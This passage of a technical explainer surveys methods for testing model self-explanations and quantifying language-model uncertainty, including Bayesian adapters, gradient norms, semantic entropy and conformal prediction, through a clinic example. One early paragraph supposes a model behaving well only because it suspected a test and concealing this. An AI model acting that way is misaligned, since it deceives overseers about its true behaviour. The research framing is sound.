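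Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the more varied data from CHIVE. Models that practiced answering yes or no to claims about their own behavior improved on new conversations, including some from a different source, and roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same text. Training them to write full explanations worked less well. When asked why it had given an answer that agreed with a planted hint, a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model became better at citing the hint if it had mattered and leaving it out if it had not, with accuracy rising from 59% to 68%. The 8-billion-parameter model did not improve. On new conversations, the trained models' explanations helped weak observers but made strong ones less accurate, because the explanations included confident, specific claims about what would change the answer, and these were often wrong.

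Before training, the same models' explanations of their odd behavior had not helped observers at all, whereas the gains on tabular data were 11% to 37%. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the tasks, since weighing a few listed features is easier to describe than a mistake in a long conversation.

### Which related inputs to use, and why not just run them

The same explanations can score well or badly depending on which related inputs the tester chooses. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and say that users should choose the kinds of inputs they care about.

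Mayne and colleagues argue for testing explanations on real cases that differ in one or two features. Edits by a language model can produce impossible patients, such as a woman in her thirties who reached menopause after 40. Larger changes can make the prediction depend on information that the explanation can't be expected to include. Suppose a model justifies its answer that a hummingbird outweighs a pea by comparing their weights. To predict its answer about a pea and a dollar bill, an observer has to know what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill. In their data, explanations improved predictions less as the number of changed features grew.

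These are good reasons, but they are decisive only where a table of real cases exists. When a language model edited questions about social stereotypes instead, the gains were just 9% and 3% for the two models tested. The clinic has real cases, so it could pair past patients who differ in one or two respects and have its own doctors make the predictions. It would learn more from this than from any published score.

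The objection that anyone could just run the edit applies here too. Karvonen and colleagues accept it but defend their test as a proxy. Explanations matter most when no edit can settle the question, such as whether a model behaved well only because it suspected a test and didn't say so. Researchers can't grade explanations of such cases directly, so they have to grade them on questions with known answers. A method that fails on those probably can't be trusted on harder questions. Success is weaker evidence, because the causes that prompt edits can reveal may differ from those that matter in harder cases.

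Someone also has to think of an edit before running it, while an explanation may point to a cause the reader had overlooked. This benefit may be smaller than it seems. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which an activation-reading tool had uncovered the cause of a strange behavior, and gave two older Claude models only a description of the behavior. In each case, the published cause was among a model's first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts.

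## Estimating a model's uncertainty with Bayesian methods

The clinic's assistant answers "high risk" in 80 of 100 runs, and the doctor wants to know why the answers vary. The uncertainty may be aleatoric, because some 58-year-old smokers who fit this description are at high risk and some are not. In that case, ordering another test would be a good response. The uncertainty may also be epistemic, because the model has learned too little about such patients, and then the doctor should ask someone better informed. Bayesian methods are meant to distinguish these two cases, which the 80% figure alone cannot do.

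### Averaging over the posterior

The posterior over settings $\theta$ of the model's weights, given the training data $D$, follows from Bayes' rule:

$$P(\theta \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{P(D)}$$

The prior $P(\theta)$ is the setting's probability before any data, and $P(D \mid \theta)$ is how well the setting predicts the data. To answer a question $x$, the ideal Bayesian model runs every setting and averages the predictions, with more weight on the settings that are more probable:

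$$P(y \mid x, D) = \int P(y \mid x, \theta)\,P(\theta \mid D)\,d\theta$$

An exact calculation is infeasible for a large model because both the average and the term $P(D)$ require summing over all possible settings of the weights. If each weight of a 7-billion-parameter model could take only two values, there would be $2^{7{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ settings. Approximating the posterior with a bell curve doesn't help much by itself, because describing the curve fully requires a table of how every weight varies with every other, which has 49 quintillion entries.

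### Splitting the uncertainty in two

Suppose the clinic somehow had a sample of settings drawn from the posterior. It could then split the uncertainty using entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. With two possible answers, entropy is 0 bits when one answer is certain and 1 bit when both are equally likely. Writing $H$ for entropy, the split is

$$\underbrace{H\big[P(y \mid x, D)\big]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[P(y \mid x, \theta)]\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y;\theta \mid x, D)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

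The aleatoric term is the entropy of each draw's prediction, averaged over the draws. The epistemic term, called mutual information, is whatever remains, and it grows as the draws disagree. Two patients can have the same average prediction and still differ completely:

| Probability of "high risk" | Average | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in every draw | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
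| 0.99 in half the draws, 0.01 in the rest | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |

For the patient in the top row, every version of the model gives even odds, so more training data of the same kind would not help. For the other patient, half the versions give one answer a probability near 1 and half give the other answer a probability near 1, and more data could show which half is right.

Mutual information has critics. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, cite work showing that it lacks properties one would expect, such as being largest when the model knows nothing. If the draws are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, the mutual information is only 0.28 bits. They split the variance instead:

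$$\text{Var}[y] = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[p_\theta(1-p_\theta)\big] + \text{Var}_\theta[p_\theta]$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability of one particular answer under a given draw. The total variance is 0.25 for each patient. All of it is aleatoric for the patient in the top row, while for the other, 0.01 is aleatoric and 0.24 is epistemic. When the draws are spread evenly, however, the epistemic variance is only 0.08, so changing the measure doesn't obviously fix that flaw.

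### A posterior over a small adapter

Most practical methods reduce the problem by keeping nearly all the weights fixed. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), an efficient form of fine-tuning, keeps each original weight matrix $W_0$ and adds the product of two thin matrices, $W = W_0 + BA$. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has almost 17 million entries, but the two matrices of a rank-8 adapter have only 65,536 in total. Researchers then estimate a posterior for the adapter alone.

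Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, introduced Laplace-LoRA, which works on an adapter that someone has already trained:

1. Measure how quickly the fit to the training data worsens as the adapter's weights move away from their trained values.
2. Approximate the posterior with a bell curve around those values, narrow in directions where the fit worsens quickly and wide where it hardly changes.
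3. For a new question, work out how much this spread in the weights would move the logits.
4. Draw sets of logits from the resulting distribution, turn each into probabilities and average them.

Even the adapters for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 have about 6 million weights, so a full table of how they vary together would have about 36 trillion entries. Laplace-LoRA therefore handles each layer separately and compresses the result.

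The table shows two tests on LLaMA 2. Winogrande is a set of commonsense questions with two options each. The health questions have four options each, and Yang and colleagues tested them with a model fine-tuned on a different set of multiple-choice questions. Calibration gaps are in percentage points. Log loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, so confident mistakes raise it sharply.

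| | Ordinary fine-tuning | Three adapters averaged | Laplace-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande (small): accuracy | 67.4% | 68.0% | 67.3% |
| Calibration gap | 31.2 | 24.7 | 2.1 |
| Log loss | 3.15 | 2.46 | 0.60 |
| Health questions: accuracy | 48.3% | 48.4% | 49.1% |
| Calibration gap | 34.2 | 31.0 | 17.9 |
| Log loss | 2.09 | 1.95 | 1.50 |

Calibration improves greatly, and accuracy barely changes. But log loss also depends on how well a model distinguishes easy questions from hard ones, and the result is less impressive in that respect. A model that gave every Winogrande answer 67% confidence would have a log loss of about 0.63, so Laplace-LoRA's 0.60 comes mostly from reducing overconfidence. On the health questions, giving each of the four options 25% would produce a log loss of 1.39, lower than that of every method in the table. A Bayesian adapter can therefore remain badly overconfident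 when, for example, a clinic fine-tunes it on one kind of patient and then uses it for another.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *BLoB*, learn the spread during fine-tuning instead of adding it afterward. Each entry of $A$ gets a mean $M$ and a standard deviation $\Omega$, and every training step uses a fresh random draw:

$$W = W_0 + B\,(M + \Omega \circ \varepsilon)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is random noise, and $\circ$ multiplies matching entries. Training favors settings that fit the data despite the noise and penalizes distributions that stray far from the prior. This approach, called variational inference, searches a family of simple distributions for the one closest to the posterior. Wang and colleagues add noise to $A$ but not to $B$, because $B$ starts at zero and noise in both would make early training unstable. Leaving $B$ without noise also halves the extra memory.

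Two later methods are simpler. For each matrix, ScalaBL learns only as many noise levels as the adapter's rank, such as eight for a rank-8 adapter. TFB sets a single noise level for an entire trained adapter by raising the noise until accuracy on a reference dataset starts to fall.

An ensemble averages the predictions of several adapters trained from different random starting points, without describing the posterior. Training compute grows with each adapter added. Monte Carlo dropout uses one adapter and randomly switches off parts of it each time it runs. In Yang and colleagues' tests, both methods improved calibration much less than Laplace-LoRA did.

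### Whether a one-number correction does as well

Temperature scaling is a far simpler way to reduce overconfidence. It adjusts a single number, the temperature in the softmax formula, until the probabilities fit a set of held-out questions with known answers. The most probable answer stays the same, but a model that was 99% sure might become 80% sure. In a second comparison by Yang and colleagues, Laplace-LoRA had a smaller calibration gap than temperature scaling on five of six datasets. On the small Winogrande set, the gaps were 7.8 points for Laplace-LoRA and 12.8 for temperature scaling.

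The advantage mostly disappears with newer models. In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) compared the adapter methods on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. On the kind of test used in earlier papers, temperature scaling was about as good as BLoB and TFB at every size. Samplawski and colleagues attribute this to the tests, because fine-tuning on them adds little to what the models already know. On one set of science questions, it raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%. When fine-tuning changes so little, a method that measures uncertainty about what the model learned from it can't show much benefit.

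On Winogrande, the Bayesian methods gave better-calibrated probabilities than ordinary fine-tuning when the training set was small, but the results of all methods converged as the set grew. This is expected in theory, because more data narrow the posterior.

The researchers also fine-tuned a vision model on questions about radiology images and then added heavy noise to the test images. The ordinary model still assigned high probability to its wrong answers, while the Bayesian models' confidence fell sharply. Temperature scaling was again competitive, which is somewhat surprising because its single parameter was fitted only to clean images.

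The clearest evidence for the Bayesian methods came from active learning, in which a model's uncertainty determines which examples people should label next. Training began with 10 labeled examples, and 10 more were added at a time. Every Bayesian method except Laplace-LoRA reached a lower log loss than the non-Bayesian methods, and ScalaBL did especially well. The result is less decisive because Samplawski and colleagues developed ScalaBL themselves. They also chose examples by mutual information for the Bayesian methods but by total entropy for the others, so the selection rule may explain part of the difference. Still, separating the two kinds of uncertainty should matter most when choosing which examples to learn from next.

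*Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports a similar pattern for another variational method, on models with up to 30 billion parameters. Calibration improved most when the test questions differed strongly from the training data, and simpler corrections applied after training were still effective when the difference was small.

These methods take more computing resources to use than to train. In the benchmark, each sampling method ran the model 10 times per question, and all were much slower than a single run. Laplace-LoRA avoids the repeated runs but needed far more memory than the others, and the gap grew with model size. Yang and colleagues had reported that it needed only 1–5% extra memory. The two findings are compatible because Yang and colleagues measured memory during fine-tuning, while Samplawski and colleagues measured it as the model answered questions.

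Temperature scaling is the sensible first choice for a clinic that fine-tunes an open model and has a few hundred labeled cases to spare. A Bayesian adapter is worth trying if labels are very scarce or if the clinic wants to know which cases to label next.

### One gradient instead of many models

All the adapter methods need the fine-tuning data or a similar dataset. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier estimate epistemic uncertainty for a finished model without any data, though they still need its weights. They compute the gradient $g$, which records how much the probability of the answer would change if each weight moved slightly. If $\Sigma$ describes how uncertain the weights are, the epistemic variance is approximately

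$$\text{Var}_\theta[p_\theta] \approx g^\top \Sigma\, g \;\propto\; \lVert g \rVert^2$$

The last step assumes that all weights are equally uncertain and vary independently. For example, if there are two weights with slopes of 0.3 and 0.4, the squared norm is 0.25. If the slopes are 0.03 and 0.04, the same shift in the weights would hardly change the answer, and the squared norm is a hundred times smaller.

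Real weights are not all equally uncertain, but developers rarely release their training data, and Grünefeld and colleagues argue that using substitute data would distort the estimate more than assuming equal uncertainty. They tested this on a small text classifier whose training data they had. The equal-uncertainty assumption ranked test cases almost exactly as the full data did (a correlation of 0.979), while substitute data drawn from a single topic did slightly worse (0.920 to 0.962). On toy problems, the estimate's agreement with more exact posterior calculations ranged from moderate to nearly perfect, but those calculations are feasible only for networks far smaller than a language model.

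They then tried the method on four language models with two sets of questions. TriviaQA tests factual recall, and TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions. Each number is how often a correct answer got a better score than a wrong one, and guessing would give 0.5.

| | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy (spread of repeated answers over meanings) | 0.55 | 0.54 |
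| Aleatoric estimate | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Epistemic estimate (gradient) | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Aleatoric and epistemic together | 0.61 | 0.63 |

The combined estimate was best on misconceptions, and asking the model was best on trivia. Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that the gradient is informative when a popular answer competes with the true one, but not when the model has memorized something false. The results fit this explanation, though the gradient contributes little. Most of the 0.63 comes from the aleatoric estimate, which is $p(1-p)$ averaged over the tokens of the answer and requires only token probabilities.

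The method is 46 to 107 times faster than the alternatives, because it needs only one forward and one backward pass after the model has answered. But its scores have no natural scale and can't be compared between models. A predictor trained on the scores of three models did no better than chance on the fourth. Grünefeld and colleagues conclude that the results vary too much for anyone to rely on them for individual answers, as the doctor would need to.

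The scores may be more useful for long written reasoning. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) recorded the gradient and two entropy-like measures at every token and summarized their course in 30 features. Simple classifiers trained on these features scored up to 0.81 at predicting whether the final answer to a math problem was right, and for one model they reached 0.80 using only the first 300 tokens. Uncertainty tended to fall more steeply in correct solutions. On logic puzzles, scores ranged from 0.80 down to about chance, depending on the model. The classifiers take a Bayesian quantity as input, but they learn to recognize patterns in it from answers already marked right or wrong. The gradient features were slightly less predictive than the entropy-like ones.

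### Working from text alone

With a closed model, the clinic can only compare repeated answers. Verdicts of "high risk" or "low risk" are easy to count, but free text is harder because two answers can say the same thing in different words. Semantic entropy, best known from a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues, addresses this by using a second model to group answers with the same meaning, then calculating the entropy over the groups.

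Suppose the doctor asks ten times what most likely causes the patient's chest tightness. Seven answers describe angina in various words, two blame acid reflux and one suggests a strained muscle. The semantic entropy is

$$-(0.7\log_2 0.7 + 0.2\log_2 0.2 + 0.1\log_2 0.1) \approx 1.16 \text{ bits}$$

Counting ten differently worded answers as different would give an entropy of 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten answers. The entropy depends heavily on how the answers are grouped. If four of the seven mention angina and three mention narrowed coronary arteries, a stricter program might separate them, and the entropy would rise to 1.85 bits with no change in the answers. Some versions weight each group by the probability the model gave to the answers in it, which requires token probabilities.

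The result also describes the question as a whole, not any one answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* distinguishes between methods on this basis. The angina answer and the muscle answer both get 1.16 bits, so a doctor who sees only the muscle answer would learn that the answers vary, but not that hers differs from the others.

How well semantic entropy works depends on the task. Ou and colleagues found that, for the small model Qwen3-1.7B, it ranked a correct trivia answer above a wrong one 70% of the time. On school math problems answered without written reasoning, the figure was 46%, which is indistinguishable from chance. Grünefeld and colleagues got 55% on the same trivia dataset with other models, so a single published score is weak evidence of how well the method will work with the model a clinic uses.

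Another approach is to vary the wording of the prompt. Suppose the clinic writes the description in ten ways. Five wordings always get the answer "high risk", and the other five get it half the time. The overall rate of "high risk" is 75%, which gives an entropy of 0.81 bits. The average entropy within a wording is 0.50 bits, so the remaining 0.31 bits come from the choice of wording. The arithmetic is the same as for the posterior, with wordings in place of weights. A small difference is weak evidence that wording matters, because with ten runs per wording, chance would produce a difference of about 0.07 bits on average even if wording had no effect.

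Semantic entropy is not a Bayesian method, because it uses only one setting of the weights. In the formula for splitting uncertainty, it corresponds to the entropy under a single draw of the weights. An ensemble of prompts uses a handwritten list of wordings, so it isn't Bayesian either unless someone gives the wordings prior probabilities and updates those probabilities on data.

| Method | What varies | Bayesian? | Access |
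|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace-LoRA, BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB | Adapter weights | Yes, approximately, but only for the adapter | Weights and data |
| Ensemble of adapters | Separately trained adapters | Loosely: the members stand in for posterior draws | Weights and data |
| Gradient norm | Nothing; it estimates the effect of small weight changes | Derived from a Bayesian formula with an assumed posterior | Weights |
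| Temperature scaling | Nothing | No | Logits and labeled answers |
| Semantic entropy | Sampled answers | No | Text, or token probabilities in some versions |
| Ensemble of prompts | Wording | Usually not | Text |

### Is learning from the prompt itself Bayesian?

A closed model might still do something like Bayesian inference internally. If the clinic's prompt lists 30 past patients with their outcomes before describing the new one, the model can pick up the pattern through in-context learning, with no change to its weights. In the Bayesian interpretation, pretraining gave the model a prior over possible tasks, and the examples in the prompt update it. The clinic could then measure epistemic uncertainty just by changing the examples.

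*Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (Jayasekera, Si and colleagues, 2025) explains that this reading is justified under exchangeability, which conformal prediction also needs. Here, exchangeability means that the model gives a series of examples the same joint probability in any order. For models that meet this condition, and only for those, a theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti guarantees that some prior and some hidden parameter would produce exactly the same predictions, even if neither appears anywhere in the model.

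Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, approach the question through a related requirement, the martingale property. A Bayesian forecast can't be expected to drift when the forecaster adds data that it made up itself. Take a forecaster who starts with no preference and sees 6 high-risk patients among 10. The forecast for the next patient is 7/12. If the forecaster now invents an eleventh patient using that probability, the forecast becomes 8/13 after an invented high-risk patient and 7/13 otherwise. The average is

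$$\tfrac{7}{12}\cdot\tfrac{8}{13} + \tfrac{5}{12}\cdot\tfrac{7}{13} = \tfrac{7}{12}$$

which is where it started. A language model can go through the same exercise. If its average forecast moves after it has read its own inventions, it is not doing Bayesian inference on exchangeable data.

Jayasekera and colleagues write that language models often violate exchangeability. To make the order of the examples matter less, they shuffle the examples several times and average the predictions. They then have the model answer an invented question, add the answer to the prompt, and measure how much the entropy of its prediction for the real question falls on average. The largest fall they can find is a lower limit on the epistemic uncertainty, since uncertainty that disappears with more examples can't be aleatoric. The proof assumes a truly Bayesian model, so for a language model that only roughly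 behaves like one, the limit is better read as an estimate.

In a small experiment for *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, Qchohi and Rossi (2026) trained a six-layer network to infer arithmetic rules from examples and estimated a posterior over its weights. As they added examples to the prompt, accuracy rose steadily, but epistemic uncertainty rose before it fell. They don't regard this as a contradiction of Bayesian theory, because the posterior concerns what the network learned in training, before it saw the examples in the prompt. For the same reason, even if the Bayesian reading held perfectly, the clinic could use it only to measure uncertainty about the task that the 30 patients illustrate, not about the medical knowledge in the weights.

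The clinic can test its own prompt by shuffling the order of the 30 patients. If the rate of "high risk" answers changes by more than chance would explain, the model's use of the examples is not Bayesian in this sense.

### Do the two kinds of uncertainty fit language models?

Nearly everything above relies on dividing uncertainty into a reducible and an irreducible part. Ou and colleagues call this division too crude for language models, because developers can't use it to find where in the process the variation arises. They instead distinguish four sources: the input, the weights, the token probabilities and the random drawing of tokens. This list is practical for someone repairing a system, because different fixes act directly on different sources. Lowering the temperature changes the drawing, for example, while rewording the prompt changes the input. But the sources are not independent,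 as Ou and colleagues acknowledge, because any change to the input or the weights also changes the token probabilities.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, keep the division between epistemic uncertainty and chance, but they count uncertainty as epistemic if some available experiment would reduce it. The division therefore depends on what someone can find out. Even a coin toss, the standard example of pure chance, is more predictable to a person who knows exactly how the coin left the hand. For a language model, the experiment could be more training, a clarifying question or a document search.

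In the clinic, the description doesn't mention whether the tightness goes away when the patient rests. More training would never supply this fact, so to a developer the resulting uncertainty is aleatoric. The doctor can just ask, which makes it epistemic for her. The value of asking is the expected fall in entropy:

$$I(Y; C \mid x) = H\big[P(Y \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{C}\Big[H\big[P(Y \mid x, C)\big]\Big]$$

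Here $C$ is the patient's reply. Suppose there is a 75% chance the patient says the tightness goes away with rest, and that this reply would raise the rate of "high risk" to 95%. Otherwise, the rate would fall to 35%. The entropy is 0.72 bits before the question and 0.45 bits on average after the reply, so the information gain is 0.27 bits. The doctor could compare this with the gain from other questions and ask the most informative one first.

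The same example explains a confusion that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues find in earlier work. One method measured how much of a model's uncertainty a clarification would remove, and labeled that amount aleatoric because it came from the data. But aleatoric uncertainty is by definition irreducible, and the method was meant to show when to ask the user for a clarification that would reduce the uncertainty.

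Measured values don't always separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty either. Qchohi and Rossi replaced some of the labels in their prompts with random ones. Random labels are the textbook source of aleatoric uncertainty, but the epistemic estimate rose too. They conclude that recent analyses of how to separate the two, including a 2025 analysis by Kirchhof and colleagues, may not apply to in-context learning.

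Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' version seems the most useful to a doctor, and even more useful for agents, programs that can look things up or ask questions before they act, because they have to choose the action that would resolve the uncertainty. Its weakness is in how it measures the gain from a clarification. The formula requires the model's predictions after each possible reply to average out to its original prediction, which language models don't guarantee. If that average were closer to 50% than an original prediction of 80%, the computed gain could be negative.

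### When a wrong model looks certain

Suppose the assistant's training texts mostly describe heart disease in men. A woman with fatigue and an aching jaw is at high risk, but the assistant answers "low risk" 100 times out of 100. The semantic entropy is 0 bits, and if other wordings of the description give the same answer, the difference between wordings is also 0 bits.

A Bayesian adapter may not reveal an error that lies in the base model's weights. Laplace-LoRA and BLoB place a posterior over the adapter and treat the billions of original weights as known, so every draw can share the error. More training data of the same kind would only narrow the posterior around the wrong answer. An ensemble of adapters on one base model has the same problem.

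The trivia results fit this account. The gradient-based estimate of epistemic uncertainty did hardly better than guessing on those questions, and Grünefeld and colleagues note that a model can make factual errors even when different settings of its weights agree. Measures of agreement failed in the same way on the hard questions that Hayes and colleagues used. Ou and colleagues found lower uncertainty in larger models, which is an improvement only to the extent that those models are also right more often.

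The uncertainty scores alone don't show this failure, so someone has to compare them with known outcomes. The clinic could take past patients for whom the assistant gave the same verdict in every run and count how often it was wrong. If 150 such patients include 12 errors, a unanimous verdict is wrong about 8% of the time. Even with no errors among the 150, the true error rate could be as high as 2%, at 95% confidence. The clinic should also count errors separately for groups such as women, because a low overall rate can hide a high rate in a small group. Conformal prediction also compares scores with known outcomes, and uses the comparison to set a threshold on the scores.

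Even an accurate uncertainty estimate doesn't explain the answer. A patient with an 80% probability of "high risk" and one with an 80% probability of "low risk" both have an entropy of 0.72 bits, because entropy depends only on how the probability is divided, not on which answer is more likely. It also doesn't show how smoking or cholesterol affected the answer. The model's answers may vary for one patient because the description leaves out a key symptom, and for another because two symptoms suggest opposite answers, yet both patients can have the same entropy. To learn which part of the description is responsible, the doctor has to edit it again and measure the change in entropy rather than in the verdict.

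## Turning scores into answer sets with a stated error rate

The usual form of conformal prediction is called split conformal prediction because it keeps the calibration set separate from the data that trained the model. It has five steps.

1. Choose an error rate $\alpha$.
2. Choose a nonconformity score, a number that is higher the worse a candidate answer fits the question according to the model. A common choice is one minus the model's probability for the answer.
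3. Compute the score of the correct answer for each of the $n$ cases in the calibration set.
4. Sort these scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in place $k$, where $k$ is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ rounded up.
5. For a new case, return every candidate answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose the doctor asks the assistant to choose among four causes for the 58-year-old's chest tightness. The clinic has 99 past patients with confirmed causes and accepts an error rate of 10%, so $k$ is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the set contains angina and acid reflux.

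| Cause | Probability | Score | Calibration scores at least as high | p-value | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angina | 0.62 | 0.38 | 41 | 0.42 | Yes |
| Acid reflux | 0.21 | 0.79 | 13 | 0.14 | Yes |
| Muscle strain | 0.12 | 0.88 | 7 | 0.08 | No |
| Anxiety | 0.05 | 0.95 | 2 | 0.03 | No |

Campos and colleagues describe an equivalent version of the procedure that uses p-values. A candidate's p-value is $(k+1)/(n+1)$, where $k$ is the number of calibration scores at least as high as the candidate's own. The set contains every candidate whose p-value is above $\alpha$. With the p-values, the doctor can see that muscle strain only just missed the set and would have been included at an error rate of 5%.

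### Why the guarantee holds

Add the score of the new patient's correct answer to the 99 calibration scores and sort all 100. If the patients are exchangeable and no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places. The set contains the correct answer exactly when the new score lands in one of the first 90, which has a probability of 90%. In general,

$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) = \frac{k}{n+1}, \qquad 1-\alpha \;\le\; \frac{k}{n+1} \;<\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

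because rounding up adds less than one to $k$. Ties can only raise the coverage, so the lower limit holds with or without them, but the upper limit needs scores without ties.

This argument doesn't depend on the model's accuracy. But the clinic has to finalize the score before looking at the calibration answers, and separately check whether exchangeability is realistic.

A lower error rate requires more calibration cases. For an error rate of 1%, $k$ is $0.99(n+1)$, rounded up, which exceeds $n$ when there are fewer than 99 cases. The threshold is then infinite, and every set contains every answer. With exactly 99 cases, the threshold is the highest calibration score, so one patient with a wrongly recorded diagnosis could determine it.

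The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets, but the clinic has only one. With 99 independent cases and an error rate of 10%, about 6% of calibration sets would give true coverage below 85%. With 1,000 cases, coverage would usually be between 88% and 92%.

### A bad score gives large sets

If the clinic replaced the assistant's scores with random numbers, each candidate cause would pass the threshold 90% of the time. The sets would still be valid, because they would contain the correct cause for 90% of patients, but they would be useless, because they would contain 3.6 of the four causes on average.

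*Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, by Ashby, Nguyen and Luo, reviews 106 studies of conformal prediction for language models. Some published answer sets are not much smaller than sets built from random scores. In an early study of four-option exam questions, LLaMA-13B's sets contained the correct answer 92.3% of the time and had 3.28 options on average. Sets built from random scores would need an average of 3.69 options for the same coverage. LLaMA-13B is very weak by current standards, and a more accurate model would produce smaller sets with the same procedure.

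The choice of score also affects the size of the sets. Adaptive prediction sets (APS) score an answer by the total probability of the answers ranked above it, plus a random share of its own. In the example, acid reflux would get a score between 0.62 and 0.83. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues) cites a classic result that using one minus the probability as the score gives the smallest sets on average, but this assumes that the probabilities are right. In one comparison of 16 models that read both images and text, sets averaged 3.96 answers with APS and 4.42 with one minus the probability, at almost the same coverage.

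A doctor may benefit more from a single answer than from a set that shrinks from four answers to three, so a small average set size may not be what the user wants. A method called SOCOP is therefore designed to produce as many single-answer sets as possible. On exam questions at a target coverage of 95%, Ashby and colleagues report that SOCOP gave single answers for 41% of questions, compared with 36% for a method that minimizes average set size.

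Strong models cause a different problem, which is that some patients get an empty answer set. If the assistant's top answer is right for 97% of patients, that answer alone has an error rate of 3%, well below the allowed 10%. The procedure then excludes correct answers until coverage falls to about 90%. If coverage is exactly 90%, at least 7% of patients get an empty set. An empty set means that the model was less sure than usual, not that all four causes are wrong. The clinic can choose a lower error rate, or it can always keep the top answer, since adding an answer cannot lower coverage.

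### Answers that nobody can list

When the doctor asks for a diagnosis in free text, the software can't score every possible answer. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that calibrates the sampling instead. The model writes one answer at a time. The software discards an answer if the model gave it too low a probability or if it nearly repeats an earlier one, and otherwise adds it to the set. Sampling stops when a confidence score for the whole set is high enough or the number of samples reaches a fixed limit.

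This involves three thresholds, for quality, similarity and stopping. For each combination, the researchers count the calibration questions that end without an acceptable answer in the set, and test whether the true failure rate could be above the accepted level. Suppose there are 200 calibration questions, the accepted failure rate is 10% and the significance level is 5%. A combination tested alone passes with up to 12 failures. If the clinic tries 20 combinations and applies Bonferroni's correction, the limit for each drops to 8.

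The resulting guarantee has two levels:

$$P\Big(P\big(\exists\, y \in C_\lambda(X): A(y)=1 \,\big|\, D_{\text{cal}}\big) \ge 1-\varepsilon\Big) \ge 1-\delta$$

Here $\lambda$ stands for the three thresholds, $D_{\text{cal}}$ is the calibration data, and $A(y)=1$ means that answer $y$ is acceptable. With $\varepsilon$ at 10% and $\delta$ at 5%, at least 95% of calibration sets give thresholds with a true coverage of 90% or more. This protects the clinic from an unlucky calibration set but tends to make the answer sets larger. On school math problems with a coverage target of 70%, Ashby and colleagues found coverage of about 75%.

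When no combination passes the test, Quach and colleagues reject the task or fall back on a trivial solution for every question, including the easy ones.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as acceptable. In one experiment, models wrote reports on X-rays, and a program extracted the findings from each report and compared them with a radiologist's findings. If the program doesn't detect that a report omits a fracture, it can count that report as acceptable, and the report can then satisfy the guarantee.

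### Scores from repeated answers

Quach and colleagues use the probability of each sampled answer, which the leading closed models don't reveal. A method called LofreeCP, which Su and colleagues published in 2024, replaces it with how often the answer appears. In Ashby and colleagues' account, the score is

$$s(x,y) = -F(y) + \lambda_1 H(x) - \lambda_2\,\text{sim}(y, y_{\text{top}})$$

where $F(y)$ is the share of samples that gave answer $y$, $H(x)$ measures how scattered the answers to question $x$ are, and the last term measures how similar $y$ is to the most frequent answer. The two weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are settings. Among the doctor's ten free-text answers about chest tightness, angina has a frequency of 0.7, acid reflux 0.2 and muscle strain 0.1. Ten samples allow only ten different frequencies, so many answers would tie without the other two terms.

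Estimating a probability to within one percentage point could take 9,604 samples. LofreeCP doesn't need that many samples because conformal prediction requires only a score that ranks answers sensibly. ConU, another method from 2024, first groups answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does. It then scores an answer by the size of its group and by its similarity to other large groups.

Ashby and colleagues found that methods without token probabilities had, on average, coverage closer to the target and smaller sets than methods that used them. They had expected the opposite. The proposed explanation is that token probabilities are poorly calibrated and reflect wording as well as meaning. This could explain the larger sets but not the missed coverage, because the conformal guarantee holds however poor the probabilities are.

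The comparison also pools results from papers that used different models and datasets, so the difference may have little to do with token probabilities. Only one method was run both with and without token probabilities under the same conditions, and its sets averaged 1.20 answers with them and 1.26 without. A clinic with text-only access therefore probably loses little. However, there is little evidence on the models it would buy, since only 19% of the models in the reviewed studies were closed and none came from Anthropic.

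### When no sample is correct

LofreeCP and ConU assume that at least one of the sampled answers is correct. This is a serious restriction, because no threshold can add an answer that the model never generated.

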